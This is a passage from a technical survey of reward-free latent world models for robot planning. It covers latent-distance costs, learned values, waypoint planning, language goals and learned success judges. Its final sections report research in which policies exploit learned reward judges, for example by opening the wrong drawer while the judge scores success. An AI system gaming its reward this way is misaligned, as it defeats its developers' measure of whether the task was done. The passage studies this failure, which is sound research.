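LeWM did worse than both on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may suit this task poorly because it spreads the latents over 192 dimensions, when the agent's position needs only two. But a linear probe read the position from LeWM's latents as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem lay elsewhere, perhaps in the dynamics or in how well the distance between latents guides the planner.

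They also compared LeWM with GCIQL and with GCIVL, a simpler version of GCIQL that learns values without a Q-function. Both methods train a policy to prefer recorded actions that brought the agent closer to its goal than expected. Both received DINOv2 features, whereas LeWM learned its encoder from the recordings, so any difference in performance could come from the encoder, the learned value or the search. The paper's discussion compares LeWM only with PLDM and DINO-WM. The PLDM study gives clearer evidence of when learned values help, because it varied the data systematically.

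### Design choices that affect planning

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and changed one part at a time. The best choices differed between simulated navigation and real-robot recordings.

| Design choice | Simulated navigation | Real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Small DINOv2 | Large DINOv3 |
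| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
| Longest rollout in the training loss | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |
| Planner | CEM with Euclidean distance | CEM with Euclidean distance |

DINO encoders did better than V-JEPA encoders, probably because they separate objects more clearly. A moving object then changes only a few patches, which makes its movement easier to learn. The predictor needs at least two frames of context because one frame can't show how fast something is moving. Training on longer rollouts makes the predictor more robust to its own errors but makes its single-step predictions less accurate. On real-robot data, the benefit of longer rollouts outweighed this loss.

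Adding readings of the robot's position improved performance. Without them, a simulated arm got close to its goal and then oscillated, because small movements near the goal hardly changed the distance in latent space.

Terver and colleagues also tested planners that follow the gradient of the goal cost. The best of these beat CEM on simulated arm tasks where the robot could move steadily toward the goal. On navigation tasks, gradient planners often got stuck in places where every small change raised the cost, even though a longer route would have worked. Some models that could predict long action sequences well still planned badly.

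Combining the best choices improved on DINO-WM in all eight tests. The success rate rose from 64% to 79% in the two-room task and from 66% to 70% on Push-T. DINO-WM scored 96% and 90% on these tasks in its own paper. The later study averaged over several training runs and checkpoints, and the size of the gap shows that scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

### How the papers define reward-free world models

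Maes and colleagues define the reward-free setting as training on recorded observations and actions, without reward signals or task specifications. They place Dreamer and TD-MPC in a separate "task-specific" group because these need reward signals or privileged state, meaning information about the environment that the camera doesn't provide.

Researchers usually train Dreamer with rewards, but its world model doesn't need them. LEXA used that world model to pursue goal images, and DreamerV3 later reached every maze and two-room goal in the DINO-WM tests after training without rewards. TD-MPC2 fits the reward-based category better, since it failed every task in those tests without rewards.

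Terver and colleagues define JEPA world models by their training loss. The dynamics model may learn only by predicting latents, with no loss for image reconstruction, reward prediction, value or policy. DreamerV3 without rewards still doesn't qualify, because it reconstructs images. The two definitions also give different results for a model that learns values through hindsight relabelling, because its recordings contain no reward labels but its training includes a value loss.

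Neither definition covers who decides which outcome is good. LeWM's planning cost takes the goal image as given, whether a person picks it or a script does, as in the paper's tests. The reward-free label also doesn't cover the choice and timing of subgoals. The V-JEPA 2-AC researchers had to supply both for pick-and-place tasks.

The definitions also leave out how the data was collected. Maes and colleagues allow recordings from any policy that covers the environment well enough. Their Push-T recordings come from experts, and their arm recordings from a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward. For some of their simulated arm tasks, Terver and colleagues collected recordings by training TD-MPC2 agents with rewards, and took the goal images from an expert policy. Rewards therefore influenced which states were in their world model's training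 data, even though the model itself was trained without rewards.

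## 2026: Learned goal costs and values added to reward-free models

LeWM and similar planners rank candidate plans by raw latent distance. In 2026, researchers compared this ranking with what the plans achieved and often found it wrong. Many then trained a new cost or value, while others kept the model and its distance but gave the planner closer targets.

### Accurate predictions with a misleading distance

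*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that two models with equally exact predictions can differ on which of two goals is closer, so better predictions don't guarantee a better distance. For example, if goal A's latent differs from the current latent by $(1, 0)$ and goal B's by $(0, 2)$, A is closer. Multiplying the first number of every latent by 10 and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the predictions as exact as before, but A is now 10 away and B is still 2 away. SIGReg would penalise this particular stretching in LeWM, but it doesn't tie distance to the number of steps either.

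*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests two released planners, DINO-WM and its successor JEPA-WM, by executing the plans they considered. Choosing plans by latent distance worked better than chance, but it often passed over a successful plan that the search had already found. In PointMaze, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, even though the best-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search and frequent replanning made up for the poor scores, so a high success rate doesn't show that the cost function is good.

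*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared the predictor with the cost in a reproduction of LeWM on Two-Room. The model's prediction error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The cost, latent distance, had a correlation of just 0.43 with true distance. Latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so an agent far from the goal could lower its cost by moving further away.

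The arm's position can also affect the cost more than the object's, as it did when visual foresight compared pixels. In nine simulated manipulation tasks, Sakib and colleagues varied the positions of the robot hand and the object independently. Moving the hand by 5 cm raised JEPA-WM's cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target. Even when a perfect simulator replaced the world model, a planner using this cost solved none of 72 episodes.

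How badly the distance misleads a planner can depend on the training run. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* predicted in advance that LeWM would fail more often when the goal was in the other room than when it was equally far away in the same room. One checkpoint showed a difference of at least 27 percentage points, even after a generous allowance for the longer route, but the effect did not replicate with another checkpoint.

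### Testing whether the cost ranks plans correctly

Wang and colleagues call a latent space decision-metric aligned if its costs put plans in the same order as their real results. For any two plans $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ and $\mathbf{a}^{(j)}$,

$$c_{\mathrm{lat}}(\mathbf{a}^{(i)}) < c_{\mathrm{lat}}(\mathbf{a}^{(j)}) \iff c_{\mathrm{real}}(\mathbf{a}^{(i)}) < c_{\mathrm{real}}(\mathbf{a}^{(j)}).$$

Their test, Plan-Real Spearman, measures how close a model comes to this.

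1. Take a start and a goal from recordings that the model didn't train on.
2. Draw 64 random plans and compute the latent distance from each predicted end to the goal.
3. Execute the same plans in the simulator and measure how far each true final state is from the goal state.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists, and average it over 30 pairs of start and goal.

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relation, and $-1$ means one is the reverse of the other. If the true ranks of three plans are 1, 2, 3 and their ranks by latent cost are 1, 3, 2, the correlation is 0.5.

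An error bound shows when the order is safe. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted final latent is off by at most $\epsilon$. Then

$$\mu\, c_{\mathrm{real}} - \epsilon \;\le\; c_{\mathrm{lat}} \;\le\; L\, c_{\mathrm{real}} + \epsilon.$$

Plan $i$ is certain to score better than plan $j$ if the highest possible latent cost of $i$ is below the lowest possible for $j$, which means $\mu\, c_{\mathrm{real}}^{(j)} > L\, c_{\mathrm{real}}^{(i)} + 2\epsilon$. With $\mu = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a plan with a real cost of 2 is certain to beat only plans whose real cost is above 5. CEM's candidates become more similar as it runs, so this guarantee soon covers few of them. The bound shows what can go wrong, but Wang and colleagues did not measure its constants.

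Any fault in the real cost also affects the test. For Two-Room, that cost is the straight-line distance between positions, so even a perfectly aligned latent space would give a lower cost to the spot against the wall than to the doorway.

### Similar probe scores, different success rates

On Push-T, Wang and colleagues compared LeWM with versions that had extra training tasks. One version added a small inverse-dynamics network, as PLDM does. DA-LeWM had that network and a second one, which predicts the recorded action from the current latent and a goal's latent. The "all heads" version had both networks and also predicted reward and value. They then froze each encoder and fitted linear probes. The probe columns give $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains.

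| Version | State probe | Action probe | Goal-action probe | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Inverse dynamics only | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| All heads | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The probe scores hardly differ, so they would not have identified the best planner. The rank test separates LeWM from the other three versions, but it doesn't explain why DA-LeWM beat the inverse-dynamics version by almost 29 points, since DA-LeWM's rank correlation was no higher. Among the last 30 candidates of a CEM search, the correlation was near zero for every version.

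These models had trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the recordings. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, 2.7 points above LeWM's published 96%, so most of the gap after one epoch came from how quickly the models learn. Each version had only one training run.

The experiment provides little evidence about reward and value, because the scores in the table cover states and actions. For reward, Wang and colleagues used a proxy, the negative distance between chosen coordinates of the state and the goal, and for value they used the discounted sum of that proxy. They intended to use the block's position and angle, but the code read the wrong coordinates. They therefore say that the "all heads" result can't show whether correct reward and value training would help or hurt.

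A reward-free planner stays reward-free if researchers only read a value probe's scores, because the probe doesn't change the cost of any plan. If the planner ranks plans by those scores, the probe becomes its objective. Whether that objective is reward-based depends on how the probe was trained.

### Values from constructed rewards

Destrade and colleagues built a value into the latents themselves in January 2026. They defined the value of a state $s$ for a goal $g$ as minus the distance between their latents,

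$$V(s,g) = -\lVert \mathrm{enc}(s) - \mathrm{enc}(g) \rVert,$$

and trained the encoder by expectile regression to make this value fit their cost of 1 per step. The goals are the last state of a training sequence or random states from the same batch. Only after training the encoder did the researchers train a predictor on its latents.

They tested it on random recordings from two environments: a room divided by a wall with a door, and mazes with layouts not used in training. One version replaces the ordinary distance with a quasimetric. The table gives the fraction of plans that succeeded.

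| What trains the encoder | Wall, short steps | Wall, longer steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and anti-collapse losses | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Value loss, ordinary distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value loss, quasimetric | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value and prediction losses, quasimetric | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The quasimetric version did best in every test, but the evidence from the mazes is weak because the 0.09 gain has a standard error of about 0.08 with 80 test episodes. The ordinary distance did worse than the baseline in the mazes. Training on both losses at once lowered success in all three tests. A likely reason is that latents that are easy to predict aren't the same as latents whose distances measure the number of steps. Adding a prediction loss also hurt VPFlow's planning.

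This encoder is unusual because it was trained only with a value loss, on recordings that contain no rewards. *Reinforced Planning* keeps value learning separate from the encoder by training a critic on the frozen latents of LeWM and PLDM, using hindsight-relabelled goals. A second network, the learned planner, then revises a plan several times using the critic's value and gradient. The table gives success rates on Two-Room with goals 25 and 100 steps away.

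| Search and cost | LeWM, 25 | LeWM, 100 | PLDM, 25 | PLDM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, raw latent distance | 84.0% | 13.3% | 93.3% | 52.0% |
| CEM, critic | 100.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 49.3% |
| Learned planner, critic | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

Replacing the cost was enough to fix LeWM's planning at 100 steps, with the same model and search. The new cost didn't help PLDM at that distance until the learned planner also replaced CEM, so a better value can still need a better search. The learned planner runs the world model only 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. It trains only on recordings, but the researchers chose which checkpoint to keep by running episodes in the environment, so the method also used results from the task.

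### Costs learned from time order alone

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, avoided rewards and Bellman backups and trained a cost $d$ on the order of frames:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i<j}\big[\rho\big(d(z_i,z_j) - (j-i)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; m - d(z_i, z_{g'})\big)\big].$$

The first term is a regression on elapsed time, where $\rho$ is a smoothed absolute error. The second pushes the cost of frames $g'$ from other recordings to at least $m$, although some of these frames may really be close. A further loss trains the model to predict five steps in a row, the length of the planner's rollouts. Gradients from all these terms reach LeWM's encoder.

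The cost has a symmetric part and a part that depends on direction:

$$d(z_s,z_g) = \lVert \phi(z_s)-\phi(z_g)\rVert + \max_k \max\big(0,\; \psi_k(z_s)-\psi_k(z_g)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned features. The table compares this cost with raw latent distance, averaged over ten runs of the planner.

| Task | LeWM, latent distance | New encoder, latent distance | New encoder, learned cost |
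|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Two-joint arm | 96.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Push-T | 83.6% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Moving a cube | 68.0% | 82.2% | Below 82.2% |

The largest gain, on the cube task, came from changing the encoder, not from the new cost. The arm result depends on how the planner adds up costs. When the planner scored only the last predicted state, the learned cost reached 74% in a single run and LeWM reached 86%.

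On Push-T, the learned cost tracked elapsed time better than latent distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79, but planning with it worked much worse. Most of the failures came after the pusher had touched the block, when the task requires an exact position and angle. Small errors in the block's pose may change the estimated time very little. Bai and Xiong therefore use the learned cost for navigation and reaching, and latent distance for pushing and lifting, so someone has to choose between them for each new task.

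*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* also learned a cost from the time between frames. Its network estimated spatial distance less accurately than a position probe (a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99), but planning with the network worked better. The learned cost was 24% higher for crossing the dividing wall, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. This decrease conflicts with the earlier finding that the wall stretches latent distance, which is another sign that the geometry varies between trained encoders.

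The method failed on the weights released with LeWM, where the learned cost succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a linear cost. The network was trained on encoded frames, but during planning it receives predicted latents. With these weights, the predictions drifted into regions where the network had no training data.

Learning a cost from time order within recordings doesn't require judging outcomes, but, as with any regression on elapsed time, the cost is only as good as the routes they contain.

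### Costs shaped by demonstrated actions

DA-LeWM's second network learns from what a demonstrator did. Its goals lie 5, 10 or 15 steps later in the same recording, and it predicts five actions at a time. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LeWM}} + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{inv}}(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{goal}}(z_t,z_g)-a_t\rVert^2,$$

where each $a_t$ is a block of five actions and both weights are 0.1. Wang and colleagues discard the two extra networks after training, and the planner goes back to raw latent distance. The demonstrations influence a plan only through the encoder and predictor they helped train.

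The inverse-dynamics term captures what an action does, but not whether it was a good choice. The goal term adds information about how the demonstrator reached a goal, and it made the larger difference on Push-T. Lowering the goal term's weight to 0.03 cut success to 63.3%, about the same as using inverse dynamics alone. If demonstrators reach the same goal in different ways, minimizing squared error can average their actions into one that none of them would take.

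Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, used recorded actions to train the ranking directly. They added three levels of noise to a recorded route and measured how far each altered route strayed from the original. If route $i$ strayed further than route $j$, their loss requires it to have a higher planning cost:

$$\max\big(0,\; m_{ij} + c_j - c_i\big), \qquad m_{ij} = \max\big(0.02,\; 0.5\,|d_i-d_j|\big),$$

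where $c$ is the cost and $d$ the deviation. The required gap $m_{ij}$ grows with the difference in deviation, so nearly identical routes can have nearly identical costs. The encoder is a frozen DINO network, and the loss changes only the predictor.

On recordings from six kinds of robot, this step reduced the average error in the planned direction from 9.1 to 7.6 degrees. A contrastive loss, which pushes every reordering of the actions away from the original, increased it to 13.8 degrees. Both the training loss and the test count any departure from the recorded route as an error, even if another route is just as good. Chahe and colleagues also ran the model on a wheeled robot that was not in the training data. The robot followed paths towards the goal in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places.

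### An adapter trained on reports of success

In November 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos froze the encoder and the world model and trained only a small adapter network, which transforms the predicted latent and the goal's latent before the planner compares them. The adapter changes nothing at first, so planning starts with raw latent distance, which works well near a goal, and training then spreads outwards from there.

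1. Place the agent near a training goal, let it plan with the current cost, and record whether it arrives.
2. Take pairs of frames from the successful runs and treat the later frame as the better one. Remove loops in which the agent returned to an earlier position.
3. Rank frames from failed runs by how close their latents are to successful routes, and make more pairs from that ranking.
4. Train the adapter to give the better frame a lower cost than the worse one.
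5. Repeat, then start the agent from a wider area.

They tested the result on 50 pairs of start and goal in each environment, with goals that the adapter hadn't trained on.

| Test | Raw latent distance | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, two rooms and a door | 54% | 98% |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze, a U-shaped corridor | 82% | 96% |

This method requires reports of which runs reached the goal, because it relies on the order of frames only in those runs. It doesn't need labels for how much progress each frame shows, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos emphasise that they supply no shortest-path distances. The system must also be able to place the agent at chosen distances from a goal. The world model's data and training remain reward-free, but the planner now follows a cost trained on reports of success.

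Training in DotWall took 6,121 runs around 12 goals, which is practical for a simulated ball with two coordinates. The researchers acknowledge that the number of starting positions grows rapidly with more coordinates. When they moved the wall and the door, the adapted cost still ordered 86% of position pairs correctly, compared with 72% for the raw distance. They measured this on still images and didn't run the planner in the new layouts.

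The table answers the four questions for these methods, whose world models all trained on recordings without reward labels.

| Method | Who or what decides that an outcome is good | When it enters | Gradient into encoder or dynamics? | One task or any goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-trained encoder (Destrade and colleagues) | The rule that charges 1 per step; whoever picks the goal | Before the predictor trains, and at test time | Yes, the encoder | Any goal |
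| Critic on frozen latents (*Reinforced Planning*) | The relabelling rule; whoever picks the goal | After the model's training, and at test time | No | Any goal |
| Time order (Bai and Xiong) | The order of recorded frames; whoever picks the goal | During training, and at test time | Yes, both | Any goal |
| DA-LeWM (Wang and colleagues) | The demonstrator; whoever picks the goal | During training, and at test time | Yes, both | Any goal like those in the recordings |
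| Ranking of altered routes (Chahe and colleagues) | The recorded route; whoever picks the goal | Late in training, and at test time | Yes, the dynamics | Any place that an image can show |
| Adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | The success signal; whoever picks the goal | After the model's training, and at test time | No | Many goals in one environment |

### Closer targets instead of a new cost

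Several 2026 papers argue that planning fails because of how the planner uses the model. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang describe a mismatch between the step the planner scores and the step where execution stops. A planner may look 25 steps ahead and score only the last one, but execute just the first 5 before planning again. A plan that waits for 20 steps and then reaches the goal scores as well as one that sets off at once. If the planner picks a plan that waits every time, the agent never sets off. Vesessook and Yang repaired planning on Push-T and Two-Room by scoring the state where execution stops, and adding up costs along the planned path helped on a wider set of tasks.

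Timing was only part of the problem when the agent first had to move away from its goal. On a version of Two-Room with a distant door, the best single cost, with or without a learned value, gave a success rate of 26.5%. Giving the planner waypoints and a local controller raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Simply retrieving the nearest recording also worked well.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that aiming at the final goal can stop an agent even if its predictions are exact and its short search is perfect. In their example, the agent moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards the goal at $s = 2$. Its squared distance from the goal is

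$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2.$$

At $s=-1.5$ this cost is 15.3. Five actions can take the agent at most to $s=-0.875$, where the cost is 18.7. Every shorter move along that stretch also raises the cost, so the planner never moves the agent. With six waypoints along the curve, each within reach of a short plan, the same planner gets the agent to the goal.

Their method, Anchored Planning, finds a recorded segment that starts like the current image and ends like the goal image. It then plans toward the frame five steps into that segment. The table gives average success over four tasks with a frozen LeWM and goals 100 to 150 steps away. The second column gives results when a few unrelated actions had moved the agent before it started planning.

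| Method | Recorded start | Disturbed start |
|---|---|---|
| CEM, five-step plans towards the final goal | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| LeWM's usual 25-step planner | 26.6% | 26.9% |
| CEM towards a recorded waypoint | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| Replaying actions from the closest recording | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| World model choosing among eight recorded action blocks | 83.8% | 72.3% |

The waypoints clearly help, but much of the success may come from the recordings. In the fourth row, replaying recorded actions without any predictions did almost as well as using the world model to choose among them. The model helped more after a disturbance, especially on Push-T, where it raised success from 18.0% to 47.7%. The method also has to be given the number of steps to the goal. When Sakib and colleagues gave it a number that was wrong by a factor of two to three, its success rate in a maze fell from 80% to 11%.

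Sakib and colleagues' graph anchors remove that requirement. The planner links consecutive recorded frames, as well as frames from different recordings whose latents are very close. It finds the shortest path through this graph to the goal and aims at a frame a few links along that path instead of at the goal itself. On a medium maze with goals 200 steps away, changing only the target raised LeWM's success from 12% to 85%. A more intensive search towards the final goal had reached 28%.

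For Push-T, the graph also has to account for contact, because a path that jumps between recordings can move the block without any push that would cause the movement. Tripling the penalty for such jumps and choosing nearer targets along the path raised success from 30% to 71% with goals 150 steps away. The same settings reached only 13% in the largest maze, where the navigation settings had reached 87%, so a person still has to choose between them. Both settings need recordings that cover the route, and neither could make up for a world model that predicts a delicate grasp badly.

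These results are strong evidence against using raw distance to a faraway goal, but weaker evidence against learned values. On Liu and colleagues' curve, an accurate value would send the agent forward because every move reduces the number of steps left. *Reinforced Planning* reached 99.3% on Two-Room with a learned value and goals 100 steps away, although its starts and goals differ from those in the distant-door test. The length of a path through recorded frames also estimates the remaining steps, so graph anchors compute at test time much of what a goal-conditioned value function learns in training. They do this without a reward, a success signal or any change to the world model.

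## 2024 to 2026: Goals given as words or examples of success

Graph anchors give a planner nearer targets, but a person still has to supply the final goal image, and for many household jobs nobody has one. Suppose a robot has to put a mug in a dishwasher. A photograph of the finished job in that kitchen exists only if someone has already done it. The photograph also specifies one slot in the rack, one position for the towel on the counter and one pose for the robot's arm. A difference in any of these can raise the raw latent distance, even though the owner only wants the mug in the dishwasher.

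The owner could instead write an instruction, demonstrate the job or collect pictures of mugs in dishwashers. The system must then turn the words or examples into a number that a planner or policy can use. It usually does this with a learned network, which can make mistakes.

### An instruction as the planning cost

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) replaced the goal image with a written instruction. Its system, GWM, builds on a frozen video-language embedding model, a network trained to find videos that match a text. The embedding model's encoder turns a video clip into latents, and its readout turns those latents, or a text, into a vector of length 1. The better a text describes a clip, the smaller the angle between their vectors.

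The researchers train only a predictor, which works between the encoder and the readout. Planning takes four steps.

1. Draw each candidate action sequence as a few frames of the robot's arm moving against a black background, and put the current camera frame in front of them.
2. Encode these frames, and predict the latents of the video that the camera would record, including what happens to the objects.
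3. Use the readout to turn the predicted latents into a vector $v$, and the instruction and current frame into a vector $g$.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest cost, $C = -v^\top g$, which is the negative cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The predictor learns from recorded video and actions, without rewards, text labels or filtering for successful recordings. A new instruction changes $g$ but not the world model.

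The main test used 288 simulated pick-and-place tasks with instructions and pictures that were absent from training. GWM solved 87% of them. Ten vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map images and an instruction directly to actions, were trained on the same demonstrations and averaged 22%, with the best reaching 47%. On the training tasks, GWM solved 92% and the policies averaged 90%.

This test suits GWM because its planner only has to choose among 12 recorded motions, and each task can be solved with one of them. The policies have to produce the motion themselves. They still handled the cubes well, but failed by choosing the wrong cube or destination, so most of the gap between them and GWM comes from linking new words and pictures to a familiar motion. GWM's success fell to 9% without the predictor, about the rate expected from choosing a motion at random, and was 93% when the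 true future video replaced the prediction.

Li and colleagues also compared words with goal images. In 14 simulated tasks that required choosing the right object or container, GWM completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, which was given a goal image and scored the same kind of candidate motions, completed 25. The two systems use different encoders and training data, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the form of the goal. On a real arm, GWM completed 55 of 60 picks and placements, following instructions that, for example, specified the container "made of paper". When CEM had to find the pushing motion itself, the chosen push moved the named cube at least 3 cm in only 51% of 300 trials.

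### Whether a frozen similarity score is a reward model

Li and colleagues distinguish GWM's cost from reward models, which score robot videos against language to train or check a policy. The distinction concerns how a system uses the score, so the same quantity can serve as a cost or a reward. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes using the negative squared distance to a goal image's latent as a reward for reinforcement learning inside a world model, and LeWM's planner minimises essentially the same distance.

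GWM's dynamics model uses no rewards in its data or training, but its planner maximises a learned score for how well an outcome fits a task. The objective is therefore reward-based in the same sense as a goal classifier's. The score comes from an embedding model trained on videos and texts, and nobody labelled robot attempts as good or bad. Results depend on the choice of embedding model. When Li and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family, the planner solved only 33% of the tasks, even with the true future videos. With another kind of video encoder, it solved none.

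### Goals taken from demonstrations

*FF-JEPA*, from June 2026, needs neither a goal image nor an instruction. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues froze LeWM and trained a second network on its latents to predict, from the current latent, the one that a successful demonstration would reach 25 steps later. CEM then searches for actions that lead to that latent, and the cycle repeats.

They tested it on Push-T in 256 episodes per setting. Only LeWM received a goal image.

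| Start of the episode | LeWM | FF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps before the end of a demonstration | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| 75 steps before the end | 3.5% | 91.8% |
| Random position | 0% | 82.4% |

Much of this gain probably comes from the nearer targets, since recorded waypoints and graph anchors also helped LeWM greatly. What FF-JEPA adds is generating such targets without being given the final goal, which is possible because every demonstration has the same purpose. To put the block somewhere else, a user would need demonstrations that end there. Masip and colleagues also removed unsuccessful demonstrations before training, so a success signal shaped the goal even though no reward entered the loss. With only 200 carefully selected demonstrations instead of 8,318, the system still succeeded 76.2% of the time from random starts.

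Images of success can also be used to set a target directly. In *Weakly-supervised Latent Models for Task-specific Visual-Language Control*, Lee, Sin and colleagues (2025) averaged the latents of 100 photographs in which a pressure gauge was centred in a drone's view. Their planner picks the movement whose predicted latent is closest to that average. It chose correctly for about 71% of 40 test images, compared with 58% for the best language model they tried. Unlike GWM's predictor, their dynamics model is trained using the goal, because its loss rewards predictions that move towards the average.

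Averaging the latents of the success examples works if all successes look alike. If a mug on the left of the rack has the latent $(-1, 0)$ and a mug on the right has $(1, 0)$, the average is $(0, 0)$, which may not correspond to any acceptable position. A classifier can accept both the left and right positions.

### PAKT: one classifier for each task

Robot learning on real hardware often uses such a classifier as its only reward. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, a paper from September 2026, trained a robot arm to insert a peg, a memory module and two parts of an electronics assembly. PAKT uses reinforcement learning without a world model. Each task has its own classifier $f$, which looks at images from cameras on the robot's wrist and gives the reward

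$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sigmoid}(f(o_t)) > 0.85,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid turns the classifier's output into a number between 0 and 1.

To collect training data, an operator steers the robot through short attempts and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples and the rest become negative, giving about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative frames per task. The operator includes near misses, such as a half-inserted part or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The researchers then freeze the classifier and train the policy, starting from 20 demonstrations, while the operator corrects the robot when necessary.

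The policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of the 100 final attempts at each task. A fixed classifier had failed at all three tasks that Singh and colleagues tested in 2019, so the near misses, demonstrations and corrections may all have helped. The robot also starts each attempt holding the part and within a few centimetres of a fixed position, so it has fewer ways to reach a state the classifier has never seen. Johannsmeier and Narang write that the near misses reduce false positives, but report neither the classifier's error rate nor a comparison without those examples.

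### Learned judges inside a world model

A policy can also be trained in a world model while a learned judge scores the imagined result. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a growing group of such systems. False successes can occur because the judge labels a correctly predicted failure as a success, or because the world model generates a video of a success that wouldn't happen and the judge correctly labels what the video shows.

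Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a VLA policy in a video model and asked GPT-4o whether each imagined attempt had completed its instruction. A yes gives a reward of 1 and a no gives 0. The algorithm makes eight attempts from the same starting image and compares each reward $r_k$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

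Training makes actions with a positive $A_k$ more likely. If all eight attempts fail and GPT-4o judges them correctly, the algorithm discards the group. But if GPT-4o wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets $A_k = 0.875/0.354 = 2.47$ and the others get $-0.35$, so the policy is trained to repeat a failure.

The method still worked on a real robot. Success rose from 4% to 72% at putting an eggplant in a sink, from 8% to 78% at putting it in a basket, and from 40% to 58% at opening a drawer. Success at closing the drawer stayed at 62%. Sharma and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's errors can harm training and that a policy might exploit impossible physics in the video model, but they didn't measure how often either happened.

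In *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier is used to judge success from the world model's predicted frames. As the policy trained, its success rate in the world model could keep rising while its success rate in the real test environment lagged behind. The predictions became less reliable because the policy had begun to act differently from the recordings used to train the world model.

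They tried two remedies. One starts some imagined attempts just before the point where the policy usually fails, so prediction errors have fewer steps to build up. The other collects new recordings with the improved policy and trains the world model on them. The table gives average success on two groups of simulated tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
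| World model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 new recordings, every attempt imagined from the beginning | 79.7% |
| Both remedies | 82.5% |

With the total fixed at 2,500 recordings, taking 1,000 of them from the improved policy added 5 points. This resembles VICE, which used the agent's latest states to correct its classifier, but here the new data corrects the world model.

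Other systems address the same problem. According to *WorldGuide* (2026), a world model trained only on expert demonstrations tends to predict success whatever the robot does, so *WorldGuide* adds matched pairs of successes and failures to the training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also retrains its world model on each improved policy's attempts to keep up with the policy's changing behaviour. The paper notes separately that video world models follow the robot's actions imprecisely, particularly in near misses. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each imagined attempt is and gives less weight to doubtful ones.

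Few studies separate the judge's errors from the world model's. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) comes closest. With the same vision-language judge, the policy's gain on one group of tasks grew from 0.8% to 33.4% as the world model's predictions improved. On another group, the judge's errors limited the gain.

### A judge that rewards the wrong drawer

Experiments without a learned world model give better measurements of judges. A common test is how often a judge scores a random success above a random failure. In *TOPReward* (2026), Robometer, a reward model for robot videos, did so 93% of the time on 279 recorded attempts. Even at that accuracy, reinforcement learning can exploit the remaining errors.

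In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points under four rewards.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
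| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer appeared to work if you looked only at the success rate. The same thing happened when the researchers ran the policies on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measurement.

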